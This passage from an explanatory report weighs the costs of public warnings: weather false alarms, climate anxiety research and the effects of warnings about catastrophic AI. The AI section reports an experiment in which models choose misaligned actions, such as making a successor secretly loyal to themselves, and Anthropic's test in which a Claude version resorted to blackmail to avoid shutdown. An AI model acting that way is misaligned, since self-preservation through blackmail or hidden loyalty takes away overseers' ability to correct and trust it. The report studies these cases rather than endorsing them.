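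Most of the hurricane and flood studies that Trainor and colleagues reviewed also found no cry-wolf effect. Some Texans refused to leave for Hurricane Ike because they had spent a day in traffic evacuating for Rita, but that is much worse than sheltering in a cellar for a few minutes during a tornado warning. An exhausting response may discourage people more than a false alarm does.

People may also judge an alarm by the reason it was false. About 35% of Trainor's respondents defined a false alarm as a warning given without good cause, and a few accused forecasters of lying. Others defined it as a reasonable warning of a tornado that did not form. Carnation, Washington, has had eight alarms without good cause since 2020, when a faulty siren system began announcing that the dam upstream had failed. The magazine Nautilus reports that the first alarm jammed the roads, but that after a later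 one the mayor drove to the evacuation site and nobody else came. Carnation is only one town, but its residents were reacting to broken equipment, which is a better reason for distrust than an uncertain forecast.

The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises agencies to be open with the public because this can reduce scepticism. When Trainor's team wrote, the American weather service had no regular way of telling people afterwards that a tornado warning had been false, or why.

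### Warnings that include a probability

Forecasters can also state the uncertainty in the warning. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn of the University of Washington tested this with 354 students, who played the role of a road de-icing company. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night, and failing to salt them before a frost cost $5,000. Salting therefore paid off whenever the chance of frost was above 20%. This threshold works the same way as the warning threshold, but with money in place of lives.

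Some students received advice on whether to treat the roads. When the advice was good, 29 of 45 recommendations to treat them (64%) were false alarms. The false alarms were not a fault in the advice, because if a precaution is worth taking at a 20% risk, the hazard will not occur after most correct warnings.

Another version of the advice had nine more false alarms, which raised their share to 68%. Students given this version followed the advice less often, trusted it less and lost more money, according to the Society for Risk Analysis' *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015). The effect was moderate. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), LeClerc and Joslyn add that slightly reducing false alarms made no significant difference, and that students did worse when false alarms were very common or very rare.

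Adding the probability of frost to the forecast helped more than reducing false alarms did. Students followed the advice more often and made better decisions. One likely reason is that a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of frost has not obviously made a mistake when the night stays mild. But the students were playing for small prizes and saw the results of dozens of nights. People facing a volcano get little such practice, so the benefit may be smaller for them.

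Missed warnings also damage trust. In an online experiment described in Nautilus, Katharina Hembach-Stunden and colleagues asked people to decide how much to spend on protection against extreme seasons. Those who received many false alarms spent less than people with more accurate forecasts. People whose forecasts often missed an extreme season spent more, even when the forecast said they were safe, because they had stopped believing it. An official who gives a false reassurance can therefore expect people to doubt the next one, even if it is true.

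### How many lives early warnings save

Worldwide, deaths from weather disasters fell to about a third of their earlier level between 1970 and 2019, while the number of reported disasters rose almost fivefold, according to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations' weather agency. These figures imply that the average reported disaster killed about one-fifteenth as many people by the end of the period. The WMO credits early warnings and better disaster management for the fall in deaths.

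That comparison makes warnings look more effective than they are. Governments now record many small disasters that nobody would have counted in 1970, which lowers the average deaths per disaster even if no one is any safer. The fall in total deaths is more reliable evidence, but a few catastrophes can account for most of a decade's total. The period also begins with one of the worst, the 1970 cyclone in what is now Bangladesh, which killed about 300,000 people.

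Stronger buildings, storm shelters, better roads and better medical care have also helped reduce deaths. The WMO points out that death rates are higher where reliable forecasts and warnings are scarcer, but those places also tend to be poorer, so the comparison does not show how much warnings contributed. Warnings probably account for a substantial part of the fall in deaths, especially for storms that forecasters can now predict days ahead, but we cannot tell from the worldwide totals whether that part is a quarter or three-quarters.

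Better evidence comes from similar disasters before and after warnings improved. When the American weather service installed new radar in the 1990s, the share of tornadoes preceded by a warning rose from 35% to 60%. A statistical analysis found that expected deaths from tornadoes were about 45% lower after the installation. Other improvements in the same years may account for some of that reduction.

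The number of lives saved also depends on whether people receive the warning and know what to do. During the 2023 wildfires on the Hawaiian island of Maui, officials did not sound the island's 80 sirens, partly because they feared that residents would flee uphill into greater danger. They had some reason to worry, since they also use the sirens to send people from the coast to higher ground. They sent alerts to mobile phones instead, but many people never received them.

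## Climate anxiety and alarming climate messages

Nobody has shown that warnings about climate change have killed anyone. These warnings have come from thousands of scientists, politicians, journalists and campaigners over decades, and they rarely tell individuals to do anything dangerous. Critics worry that alarming messages harm young people's mental health and that frightened people will give up instead of acting. If people do give up, alarm lowers the share of deaths that a response prevents (e in the warning threshold), even if it causes no deaths itself.

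### Ten thousand young people

The best-known evidence of distress comes from a survey reported in *Climate anxiety in children and young people* (Hickman, Marks and colleagues, 2021). It covered 10,000 people aged 16 to 25, 1,000 in each of ten countries, in May and June 2021. Across all ten, 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, and just over 45% said their feelings about it negatively affected their daily lives. Three-quarters found the future frightening, 56% agreed that humanity is doomed, and 39% were hesitant to have children.

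The averages hide large differences between countries, and some of the answers are hard to reconcile.

| | Very or extremely worried | Daily life affected | Afraid | Indifferent | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 46% | 26% | 54% | 26% | 24% |
| United Kingdom | 49% | 28% | 62% | 26% | 25% |
| France | 58% | 35% | 67% | 18% | 23% |
| Nigeria | 51% | 66% | 66% | 31% | 47% |
| India | 68% | 74% | 74% | 46% | 46% |
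| Philippines | 84% | 74% | 90% | 48% | 46% |

More people were very worried about climate change in France than in Nigeria, but only about half as many in France said it affected their daily lives. In the Philippines, 90% said climate change made them afraid and 48% said it made them indifferent, so at least 38% said both. People can have both feelings at different times, but they also tend to agree with statements in questionnaires, and this tendency may be stronger in some countries than in others. Hickman and colleagues acknowledge that yes-or-no questions can exaggerate agreement, but point out that respondents agreed more often with negative statements than with positive or neutral ones.

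The 45% figure comes from a single yes-or-no question. According to Hickman and colleagues' *Poll Questions*, respondents were to say yes if their feelings affected at least one of nine things, including eating, sleeping, work, having fun and spending time in nature. Someone who enjoys the countryside a little less would therefore give the same answer as someone who can't sleep. Worry explained only about 5% of the variation in answers (a correlation of 0.22).

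The respondents were members of online survey panels, so people without internet access could not take part. The polling company did not reveal the topic in advance, but about a third of those who started the survey did not finish, and some may have left because the subject didn't interest them. The campaign group Avaaz paid for the survey but had no role in the analysis.

Later surveys have also found widespread worry. Axios' *Climate change harming young people's mental health, study says* (2024) describes an American survey as one of the largest on the subject. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* gives its sample size as 15,793. *Hope and Fear* reports that 85% of respondents were worried and 38% said their feelings affected their daily lives. In 2021, 26% of American respondents reported an effect on their daily lives, but the two surveys used different samples, so the increase may not be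 real.

*Three in four young people say climate change is affecting their wellbeing* (Orygen, 2026) reports that 76% of young people in Australia say climate change affects their wellbeing, safety or daily life. The figure could therefore include a teenager whose house flooded as well as one who worries about the future. Orygen, a youth mental health organisation, also names the economy, war and AI as sources of distress.

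### Worry and illness

Neither of the two main diagnostic manuals lists climate anxiety as a disorder, and most specialists regard it as a reasonable response to a real danger, according to *Association between climate change awareness-related psychological distress and mental health* (Peuskens, Detraux and colleagues, 2026). Therapists often teach anxious patients to see what they fear as less threatening, but Peuskens and colleagues caution that this may be the wrong approach when the threat is real.

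To identify more serious distress, psychologists mostly use the Climate Change Anxiety Scale. People rate how often thoughts about climate change make it hard to sleep, concentrate, work or have fun, from 1 (never) to 5 (almost always). In a British survey that used six of the scale's questions, 37% of respondents answered "never" to all six and another 49% averaged "rarely" or less, according to *Examining the relationship between climate concern, climate anxiety and climate action*. The remaining 14% or so were counted as having "high" climate anxiety, even if their average was just above "rarely".

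High scores were uncommon in other studies too. *Toward a unified understanding of climate anxiety* reports that most adults scored near the bottom of both this scale and its main alternative. Young adults' average scores are also usually low, though *A systematic review and meta‐analysis on the relationship of eco‐emotions* reports higher averages in several places that had recently had disasters. *Eco-anxiety or simply eco-worry?* reports that even environmental activists in Spain did not score high.

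Nobody can say exactly how many people have clinically serious climate anxiety, because there is no well-established score at which it begins. *Climate change anxiety among psychiatric outpatients* applied a proposed cut-off of 23 points to 528 patients and counted 24% of them as severe. But on the full 13-question scale, "never" scores 1 point and "rarely" scores 2. A patient who answers "never" to three questions and "rarely" to the other ten therefore reaches the cut-off, although such anxiety does not seem severe.

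People who already have a mental illness seem to be more vulnerable. Peuskens and colleagues reviewed 67 studies and found that climate distress rarely caused serious impairment, even among people at risk of mental illness. But in one of the studies, people with a current diagnosis or treatment had about three times the odds of high distress. In another, 28% of patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder had obsessions or compulsions about climate change. One example was a fear that rising temperatures would dry up a pet's water bowl, which led to repeated checking of the bowl. Without climate change, these patients might have had different obsessions, but it may have made some patients worse.

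### Whether worry damages mental health

People with more climate anxiety have lower wellbeing on average. *Meta-analysis on climate anxiety and wellbeing* puts the correlation at about −0.3, where 0 would mean no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Part of this may be because scales for climate anxiety and for depression both include questions about sleep and concentration. It is also possible that anxious people worry more about everything, including the climate.

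A Canadian study that followed 1,325 people from birth supports the second explanation. Vergunst, Prentice and colleagues (2023), in *Association of youth climate worry with current and past mental health symptoms*, found that 23-year-olds who worried more about climate change also had more anxiety, depression and suicidal thoughts. This is probably the closest the research comes to a link with deaths. But those who had been anxious as teenagers later worried more about the climate, and the researchers concluded that earlier mental health largely explained the connection between climate worry and these symptoms.

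The best way to find out whether worry causes later illness is to measure both, follow people over time and allow for their initial health. In New Zealand, people who were more concerned about climate change had slightly more distress a year later. *Longitudinal study finds no association between climate concern and life satisfaction* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2022) reports that their life satisfaction did not change. A study of 11 European countries found that worry predicted a small increase in anxiety but had little connection with later depression or sleep problems.

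Two large British studies found an even weaker link between climate concern and mental health. *Does concern regarding climate change impact subsequent mental health?* (Major-Smith, Halstead and Major-Smith, 2025) used records on 5,146 people who were asked about climate change at about age 30 and about their mental health one to two years later. It found almost no relationship between concern and later depression, anxiety or wellbeing after adjusting for earlier mental health, income, personality and other differences. Many records were incomplete, so the researchers estimated the missing answers statistically.

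*Disentangling Climate Worry and Psychological Distress* (Helminen, Jokela and Elovainio, 2026) followed 34,318 people over about six years. Their beliefs about climate change explained less than 0.1% of the variation in each later symptom of distress, while the symptoms explained between 0.1% and 0.5% of the variation in later beliefs.

These results make it unlikely that ordinary climate concern does much harm to the average British adult's mental health. They are weaker evidence about severe anxiety, which neither study measured, or about teenagers. A small effect could also matter in a large population. If 10% of people scored above the threshold for depression and scores followed a bell curve, climate concern that raised everyone's score by a tenth of a standard deviation would put about 12% above it. Major-Smith and colleagues estimated that they had less than a one-in-five chance of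 detecting an effect that small.

Even if worry caused illness, that would not show that warnings were to blame. People may be distressed because they have lived through a fire or flood, because they understand what is happening to the climate, or because of how somebody described it to them. In the 2021 survey, worry was greatest in poorer countries that climate change had already affected. Among the richer countries, it was highest in Portugal, which had suffered severe wildfires. Carbon Brief's *What is climate anxiety* reports that anxiety is higher among people who have experienced the effects of climate change and among those who regularly receive information about it, such as climate scientists, journalists and teachers. But people who were already worried may be more likely to become climate scientists.

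Peuskens and colleagues note that studies of climate distress and mental health do not account for differences in the content or negativity of media coverage. Nobody has found an equivalent for climate messages of the Texas road signs, which displayed death counts on a schedule unrelated to the danger. Researchers have randomly assigned people to read different climate messages, but so far mostly to measure support for climate action, not lasting distress.

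### Gloomy messages in 63 countries

The largest such experiment, reported in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), randomly assigned 59,440 people to one of 11 short exercises or messages, or to a literary passage for comparison. One of the 11 was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change. Others included writing a letter to a child who would read it in the future, and reading how many scientists agree that climate change is happening.

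The researchers then asked participants how strongly they believed in climate change, whether they supported policies such as carbon taxes, and whether they would share a climate fact on social media. Participants could also do up to eight pages of a tedious task, picking out numbers with an even first digit and an odd second one. The researchers paid for a real tree for every page completed.

The gloomy message increased sharing of the climate fact by 12.1%, the largest increase of the 11, and it worked even on people who doubted climate change. But it also reduced the number of trees people planted, and it seemed to lower support for climate policies among the minority of participants whose initial belief in climate change was weak or moderate.

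Fear may not be why people planted fewer trees. Three other exercises reduced tree planting, including the letter to a child, which asked people to describe what they were doing about climate change. All four took longer than the rest, so participants may have had less time or patience left for the tree-planting task. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for this difference in length, five exercises increased tree planting, but some still reduced it. The researchers suggest that vivid messages about the consequences of climate change may also have made planting a few trees seem futile.

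The experiment measured all four outcomes in one sitting, so it cannot show how years of alarming news affect people. Half of the participants planted all eight trees, which left little room for any message to increase the number. The increase in sharing is also less impressive than it looks, because sharing takes almost no effort and people only said they were willing to do it. However, the gloomy message did make people more willing to share something practical, a fact about how much eating less meat and dairy can cut emissions.

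### Fear and something to do about it

A fear appeal is a message that tries to change people's behaviour by frightening them. According to communication researcher Kim Witte's 1992 theory, people who feel threatened consider whether a precaution would work and whether they could manage it. If they think both are true, they are likely to take the precaution. Otherwise they try to reduce their fear, for example by avoiding the subject or deciding that the danger is exaggerated.

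A small experiment at Yale University in 1965 shows how much a practical step can matter. Howard Leventhal and colleagues gave students booklets urging them to have a tetanus injection, some much more frightening than others. The frightening booklets made students keener on the injection but did not noticeably increase the number who got it. Some students also received a campus map with the health centre marked and help in planning when to go. About 28% of them had the injection, compared with 3% of those who received only a booklet. Practical instructions without a message about the danger did not work either, so the students apparently needed both.

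In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled the results of 127 papers on fear appeals, covering more than 27,000 people. On average, the messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour as intended. They worked better when they told people what they could do, and when the action only had to be done once. The researchers found no circumstances in which fear appeals reliably backfired. This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that frightening people usually paralyses them.

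Most of that research is about health, though, where people can protect themselves. A tetanus injection protects the person who has it, but nobody can avoid climate change by flying less, because one person's emissions make almost no difference to the total. This makes it harder to offer people an action that is both manageable and effective. One common attempt, which the oil company BP first promoted, is to tell people the size of their carbon footprint. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* reports that this failed to change behaviour. Joining with others to influence a government or company might seem more worthwhile, but it takes more effort and the result is uncertain.

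### Paralysis or action

People who want less alarming messages argue that someone who expects a catastrophe sees no point in trying to prevent it. Peuskens and colleagues cite evidence that the link between climate distress and environmentally friendly behaviour is weakest among the most distressed people. They think people may need low or moderate anxiety to take the problem seriously, but very high anxiety can stop them from acting.

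Others reply that anxiety and action usually go together. *How Does Eco-Anxiety Relate to Pro-Environmental Behavior?* (2026) combined 20 studies of 34,206 people and found an average correlation of 0.24. The correlation was 0.36 for activism and other collective action and 0.22 for private behaviour. Results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from −0.22 to 0.61, which means that in some groups anxious people may do less.

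These correlations also cannot show that anxiety leads to action. Someone who joins a climate group will hear more about the danger and may become more anxious as a result. In the Spanish study, worry helped explain why people who took climate change seriously were more willing to act, but anxiety did not. So worry may be enough to motivate people, even without the sleeplessness and poor concentration that anxiety scales measure.

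Some campaigners go further and argue that calls to soften the message serve people who want to delay action. If the danger is severe, they say, describing it mildly misleads the public and makes it easier for governments to do nothing. Hickman and colleagues similarly object to treating young people's distress as a private problem, and want governments to acknowledge it and act on climate change. In their survey, young people who felt betrayed by governments were more worried. But those who said their feelings affected their daily lives also felt slightly more reassured by governments. If government inaction were the main cause of their distress, one would expect them to feel less reassured.

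The argument about delay is a good reason to avoid understating the danger, as an official did in L'Aquila. But it does not show that more frightening messages produce more action, and people can doubt that they do without wanting delay. A communicator can also make a message less paralysing by explaining what would help, without understating the danger.

Extreme pessimism can also help delay action on climate change. In 2020, William Lamb and colleagues catalogued common arguments for doing little about it, including the claim that it is already too late. Believing that a danger is severe may affect people differently from believing that nobody can prevent it. In Helminen and colleagues' study, people who thought climate change was beyond control later felt less strain, while those who thought their own actions contributed to it felt more. Both effects were tiny, but perhaps some people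 find it a relief to believe that nothing they do will matter.

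## What public warnings about catastrophic AI have done so far

Warnings about catastrophic AI risk have caused no documented deaths. In the closest case, in April 2026, a man who had written about "our impending extinction" allegedly tried to kill the head of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. The attack injured nobody. The hazard itself has also caused no deaths, because the catastrophe has not happened.

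Critics think the warnings do harm in other ways. They say talk of extinction distracts people from the damage AI already does, frightens them needlessly, inspires violence and may bring the danger closer. Researchers have tested some of these claims in experiments. For others, the evidence is mostly what a few people have said about their own motives.

### Who is warning, and how

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

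Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* recounts that company leaders had been giving such warnings for years. In 2014 Elon Musk said, "We are summoning the demon". In 2015 Altman called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Some of the people warning about this hazard are therefore also building it, which makes their motives harder to judge than a weather forecaster's.

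Campaign groups have recently begun paying online creators to reach a wider public. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, the videos on the British group ControlAI's own YouTube channel got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration got 1.6 million, and an episode of the science show SciShow that the group sponsored got 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute, which organised an open letter in March 2023 calling for a pause in AI development, has funded 30 media projects. The creators do not always share their sponsors' fears. Hank Green of SciShow said he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us".

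In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei had already written "Humanity needs to wake up" in a January essay on the risks of AI, quoted by Platformer, and called for slower development in September and November.

Experts disagree about the size of the danger. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that most experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity. Someone could hold both views, since a 5% risk at some later date is not imminent.

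### Attention to present harms

Some researchers and campaigners worry that talk of extinction draws attention away from discrimination by algorithms, fake pornography and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three experiments in 2024, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read the headlines and opening lines of five news stories about AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated outcomes such as job losses and human extinction.

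The extinction headlines made catastrophe seem more plausible, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, and in the first experiment they increased it slightly. In the second, people who had read the headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the critics would expect. But the researchers had registered 69 predictions across the three experiments, and chance alone would make three or four look significant. After they corrected for this, the drop was just short of significance, and it did not recur in the third and largest experiment. In all groups of that experiment, people considered present harms more likely than catastrophe.

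This is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction do not crowd out other worries. It does not show what happens in a parliament or a newsroom, where time is limited and one subject can displace another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can leave documented harms less visible. Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit that promotes fairness in AI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money for the opposing camps had polarised policymakers just when AI's effects on civil rights needed more attention. Testing this would require comparing what legislators debated and what funders paid for before and after the warnings, and there seems to be no such study.

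### Fear, anger and "doom trolling"

Many people are afraid of AI, but surveys rarely show what frightened them, and worries about finding work can cause anxiety without any warning about extinction. Fortune (2026) reports a Gallup survey in which nearly half of respondents said AI made them afraid and about a third said it made them angry. The oldest members of Generation Z were the angriest, and Gallup researcher Zach Hrynowski partly blamed the job market. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that 57% of students in a five-country survey felt daunted by the future and 60% thought they would struggle to find work in a world with AI.

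The computer scientist Cal Newport nevertheless puts much of the blame on AI companies. In June 2026 Anthropic published a report about AI systems that might improve themselves beyond human control. Newport called this kind of publicity "doom trolling" and said it was damaging the mental health of tens of millions of people. His *Dear AI Companies* gives no data for that claim. As with climate messages, no study seems to have separated the effect of the warnings from other causes of anxiety.

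Newport's moral argument does not depend on that number. Newport argues that if a company believes its product might destroy humanity, it should stop making the product and try to stop everyone else, and that if it doesn't believe this, it is frightening people for profit. Newport compares Anthropic to a car maker that announces its trucks may burst into flames and says it can do nothing while less cautious manufacturers exist.

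A company could also sincerely believe that others would build the same technology less carefully if it stopped. That belief is convenient for anyone who wants to keep selling AI, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is sincere. But the danger could be real whatever the company's motives. A reader replied to Newport that oil companies in the 1970s did worse, because they knew their product was dangerous and hid it. Newport also wants AI companies to say that they don't intend to cause existential damage. If the people saying so privately feared a catastrophe, their statement would be a reassurance much like the one in L'Aquila.

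Some people in the AI industry also say that warnings are a form of advertising. In an April 2026 memo that Platformer quotes, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told staff that Anthropic was relying on fear and on the belief that only a few powerful people should be in charge of AI. A warning can make a product look powerful, but it can also attract regulation, which OpenAI has spent money fighting. Campaigners who want to close down the most advanced AI projects have nothing to sell but give much the same warnings, which makes the warnings harder to dismiss as advertising.

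### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco. It landed on a metal gate and started a small fire. Less than an hour later, 20-year-old Daniel Moreno-Gama went to OpenAI's headquarters, about 5 km away, according to the Associated Press's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). He allegedly hit the glass doors with a chair and told guards he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside.

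Police arrested Moreno-Gama there with incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene and a document called "Your Last Warning". The document called for the killing of AI executives and investors and listed names and addresses, according to *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2026). Federal prosecutors charged him with attempting to destroy property with explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm. California's charges include the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and that his lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis. In July a judge set the preliminary hearing for 19 August.

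Moreno-Gama had clearly come across warnings about AI. A Substack account in his name discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about how superhuman AI could wipe out humanity. He also posted 34 messages over about two years on an online forum run by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most advanced AI. In December 2025 he wrote there, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act" (Goldman 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*). PauseAI said none of his messages contained an explicit call to violence. On the forum of a separate group, Stop AI, he asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Stop AI says he posted nothing more after hearing that it would.

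Several people blamed the warnings. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that "doomers need to take a serious look at what they have helped incite", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, and OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, both criticised "incendiary rhetoric" about AI. The researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt told Goldman that talk of the apocalypse can radicalise young, anxious people even if nobody calls for violence.

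The extremism researcher Jordyn Abrams argues in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (2026) that people who expect the end of the world tolerate more risk and may feel that ordinary moral rules no longer apply. To someone convinced that a company is about to kill everyone, attacking its chief executive could seem like saving lives. Agustín Covarrubias, whose nonprofit encourages people to work on AI risks, rejected the blame but agreed that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as justifying extreme action.

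Groups that warn about AI, including PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute, quickly condemned the attack. Other people pointed out that AI executives had used the same language. Altman wrote after the attack that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified", but asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric". Mauro Lubrano, who studies violence against technology, told Goldman that it was wrong to lump peaceful campaigners with extremists, and that ignoring the campaigners' concerns could make violence more likely. Valerie Sizemore of Stop AI thought that nonviolent protest gave frightened people an alternative to violence.

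Warnings probably influenced whom Moreno-Gama allegedly chose to attack. Nobody knows whether he would have turned violent without them. If he was psychotic, he might have fixated on some other danger, just as patients obsessed with climate change might otherwise have been obsessed with something else. But even very rare reactions matter when the audience is large. One video about AI risk has had 10 million views, so if one view in 10 million led to violence, we should expect one attack.

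Earlier, in November 2025, OpenAI told staff to stay in their offices after callers told police that Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of the protest group Stop AI, had threatened to murder people there. Kirchner had reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence and allegedly assaulted another leader of the group. He was still missing in April 2026.

Abrams also mentions the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths, whose leader had come to see AI as a threat to humanity and embraced violence to stop it. The dead included a landlord, a border guard, the parents of one member and two people from the group itself. None of the killings seems to have been an attempt to stop AI, and the group had several other unusual beliefs and private quarrels. These might be the deaths most plausibly attributed to AI warnings, but counting them as response deaths would require evidence that fear of AI led to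 the killings, and nobody has produced any.

Other recent violence had little to do with fears of extinction. Days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who supported a local data centre, and left a note reading "no data centers". Residents oppose such buildings mostly because of noise and electricity bills. In April, Axios's *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026) found no clear trend of AI-related violence, while in July Abrams described a real trend of violence against technology. Axios's description fits better, because the incidents are few and their motives differ.

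### Founders and investors

Unlike hurricane warnings, warnings about AI may change the probability of the hazard itself (p in the warning threshold). People who hear that a technology could be extremely powerful may want to build it first, or to build it more safely than anyone else.

There is fairly good evidence that warnings about catastrophic AI motivated some founders of AI companies. Altman and Musk both warned about superhuman AI before they helped found OpenAI in December 2015. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had interested many people in human-level AI, helped DeepMind get funding, and played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have exaggerated, since the remark was partly a jab at a critic. But Anthropic's founders also promised to be more careful than their rivals, and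 The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that some of their early money came from Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the most influential donors to work on AI safety.

It is much less clear that the warnings made AI arrive sooner. Large technology companies were already investing heavily in AI before OpenAI existed, and its researchers might have done similar work elsewhere. But OpenAI released ChatGPT, which set off much of the present race. If the warnings brought the race forward by even a year, safety researchers had a year less to prepare. Nobody has a good way to estimate what would have happened without the warnings.

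The claim that talk of extinction attracted the more recent surge in investment is weaker. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests, more simply, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and that the rapid development that followed made more people worry about extinction. The timing fits, since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and the best-known public warnings came the following spring.

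### AI systems that learn from stories about AI

Warnings could also make AI more dangerous by becoming part of the text it is trained on. Chatbots learn by predicting the next word in text, much of it from the internet. If most of the AI systems in that text deceive people and resist being switched off, a chatbot might learn that AI behaves this way.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training several small models from scratch on text that differed only in its content about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on web text with most material about AI removed, along with hostile portrayals of other intelligent beings. They trained two more on ordinary text mixed with about 1% invented documents, such as news stories, research papers and film plots. The AI in these documents misbehaved in one model's training text and behaved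 well in the other's.

The researchers then described situations to each model and asked it to choose between two actions. In one situation, the model was designing a successor and could make it loyal to its developers or secretly loyal to itself. The table shows how often each model chose the bad, or "misaligned", action.

| What the model had read | Situations like those in the invented documents | Other situations |
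|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added stories of AI misbehaving | 51% | 40% |
| Added stories of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Ordinary text about AI seems to have made the models worse, because removing it reduced bad choices by 14 to 18 percentage points. But the removed text included science fiction, news and advertising as well as warnings, so it is unclear how much of the difference the warnings caused.

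Adding millions of documents about AI misbehaving to the training data had surprisingly little effect. Bad choices rose by six percentage points in situations like those in the documents and did not rise in others. Picking answers at random would give a score of 50%, so a score of 51% does not show a tendency to behave badly.

Developers train a raw model further to turn it into a helpful assistant. After this step, the model first trained on stories of misbehaviour made fewer bad choices than the one first trained only on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model if its earlier training data clearly described it. But in some versions of the experiment, where they added the stories only near the end of the initial training, an increase in bad choices remained after the further training.

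These models were far smaller than today's leading ones, and they were tested on choosing between two written answers, which is very different from acting for hours with real tools. The results still suggest that AI developers are better placed to solve this problem than the people who write warnings. Adding stories of AI behaving well helped much more than removing text about AI, and adding them late in training achieved most of the benefit. Many of these stories describe an AI that considers a harmful action and decides against it, so developers would not need to hide the danger from the model.

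Anthropic has reported a related problem with its chatbot, Claude, one version of which resorted to blackmail in a 2025 test to avoid being shut down. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the main cause was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Leistner's *Anthropic says 'evil AI' stories were responsible for Claude's blackmail attempts* (2026) describes that text as fiction. Novels and films about murderous machines are much older than the present campaign, and they would have been in the training data even if nobody had published a serious warning.

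### GPT-2 and other possible false alarms

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue a piece of writing fairly convincingly. It released only a small version at first because it feared that people would use the full one to produce fake news and spam or to impersonate others. Many researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. The company released larger versions in stages and the full one that November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

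Critics now cite GPT-2 as an early false alarm about AI, but OpenAI had warned about misuse, not human extinction. The warning was mostly wrong about GPT-2 itself, though later, better programs did make convincing fake text cheap to produce. The precaution was worthwhile even if serious misuse was unlikely, because it only made some researchers wait nine months for a program that few people needed urgently.

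In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find unknown security weaknesses in decades-old software, and at first gave access only to selected organisations. Platformer reports that American officials urged banks to test Mythos and that British financial regulators hurried to assess the risks. Outsiders could check more of this warning than of OpenAI's 2019 warning about GPT-2, because a programmer can examine a security flaw and confirm that it exists. Nobody outside OpenAI could judge how dangerous the full GPT-2 was without having it.

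Other people can also make a careful report more alarming when they pass it on. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, told an audience in Berkeley about his video on an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested that it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did badly at first. Spartz then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", because of a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views. Viewers who later learn that the events took place in a test may become more sceptical of Anthropic's research as well as the video.

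Nobody has measured whether false or exaggerated alarms have made people ignore warnings about AI. Trippenbach and colleagues report that about 60% of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI, and that this share has held steady. But the share could also hold steady if some people stopped listening while others began to worry. One reader of Newport's post commented that people had already announced the end of the world over the 2024 models and nothing had happened. Most warnings give no date, so they cannot strictly become false alarms, but this reader had evidently lost patience anyway.

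### Laws, testing bodies and money

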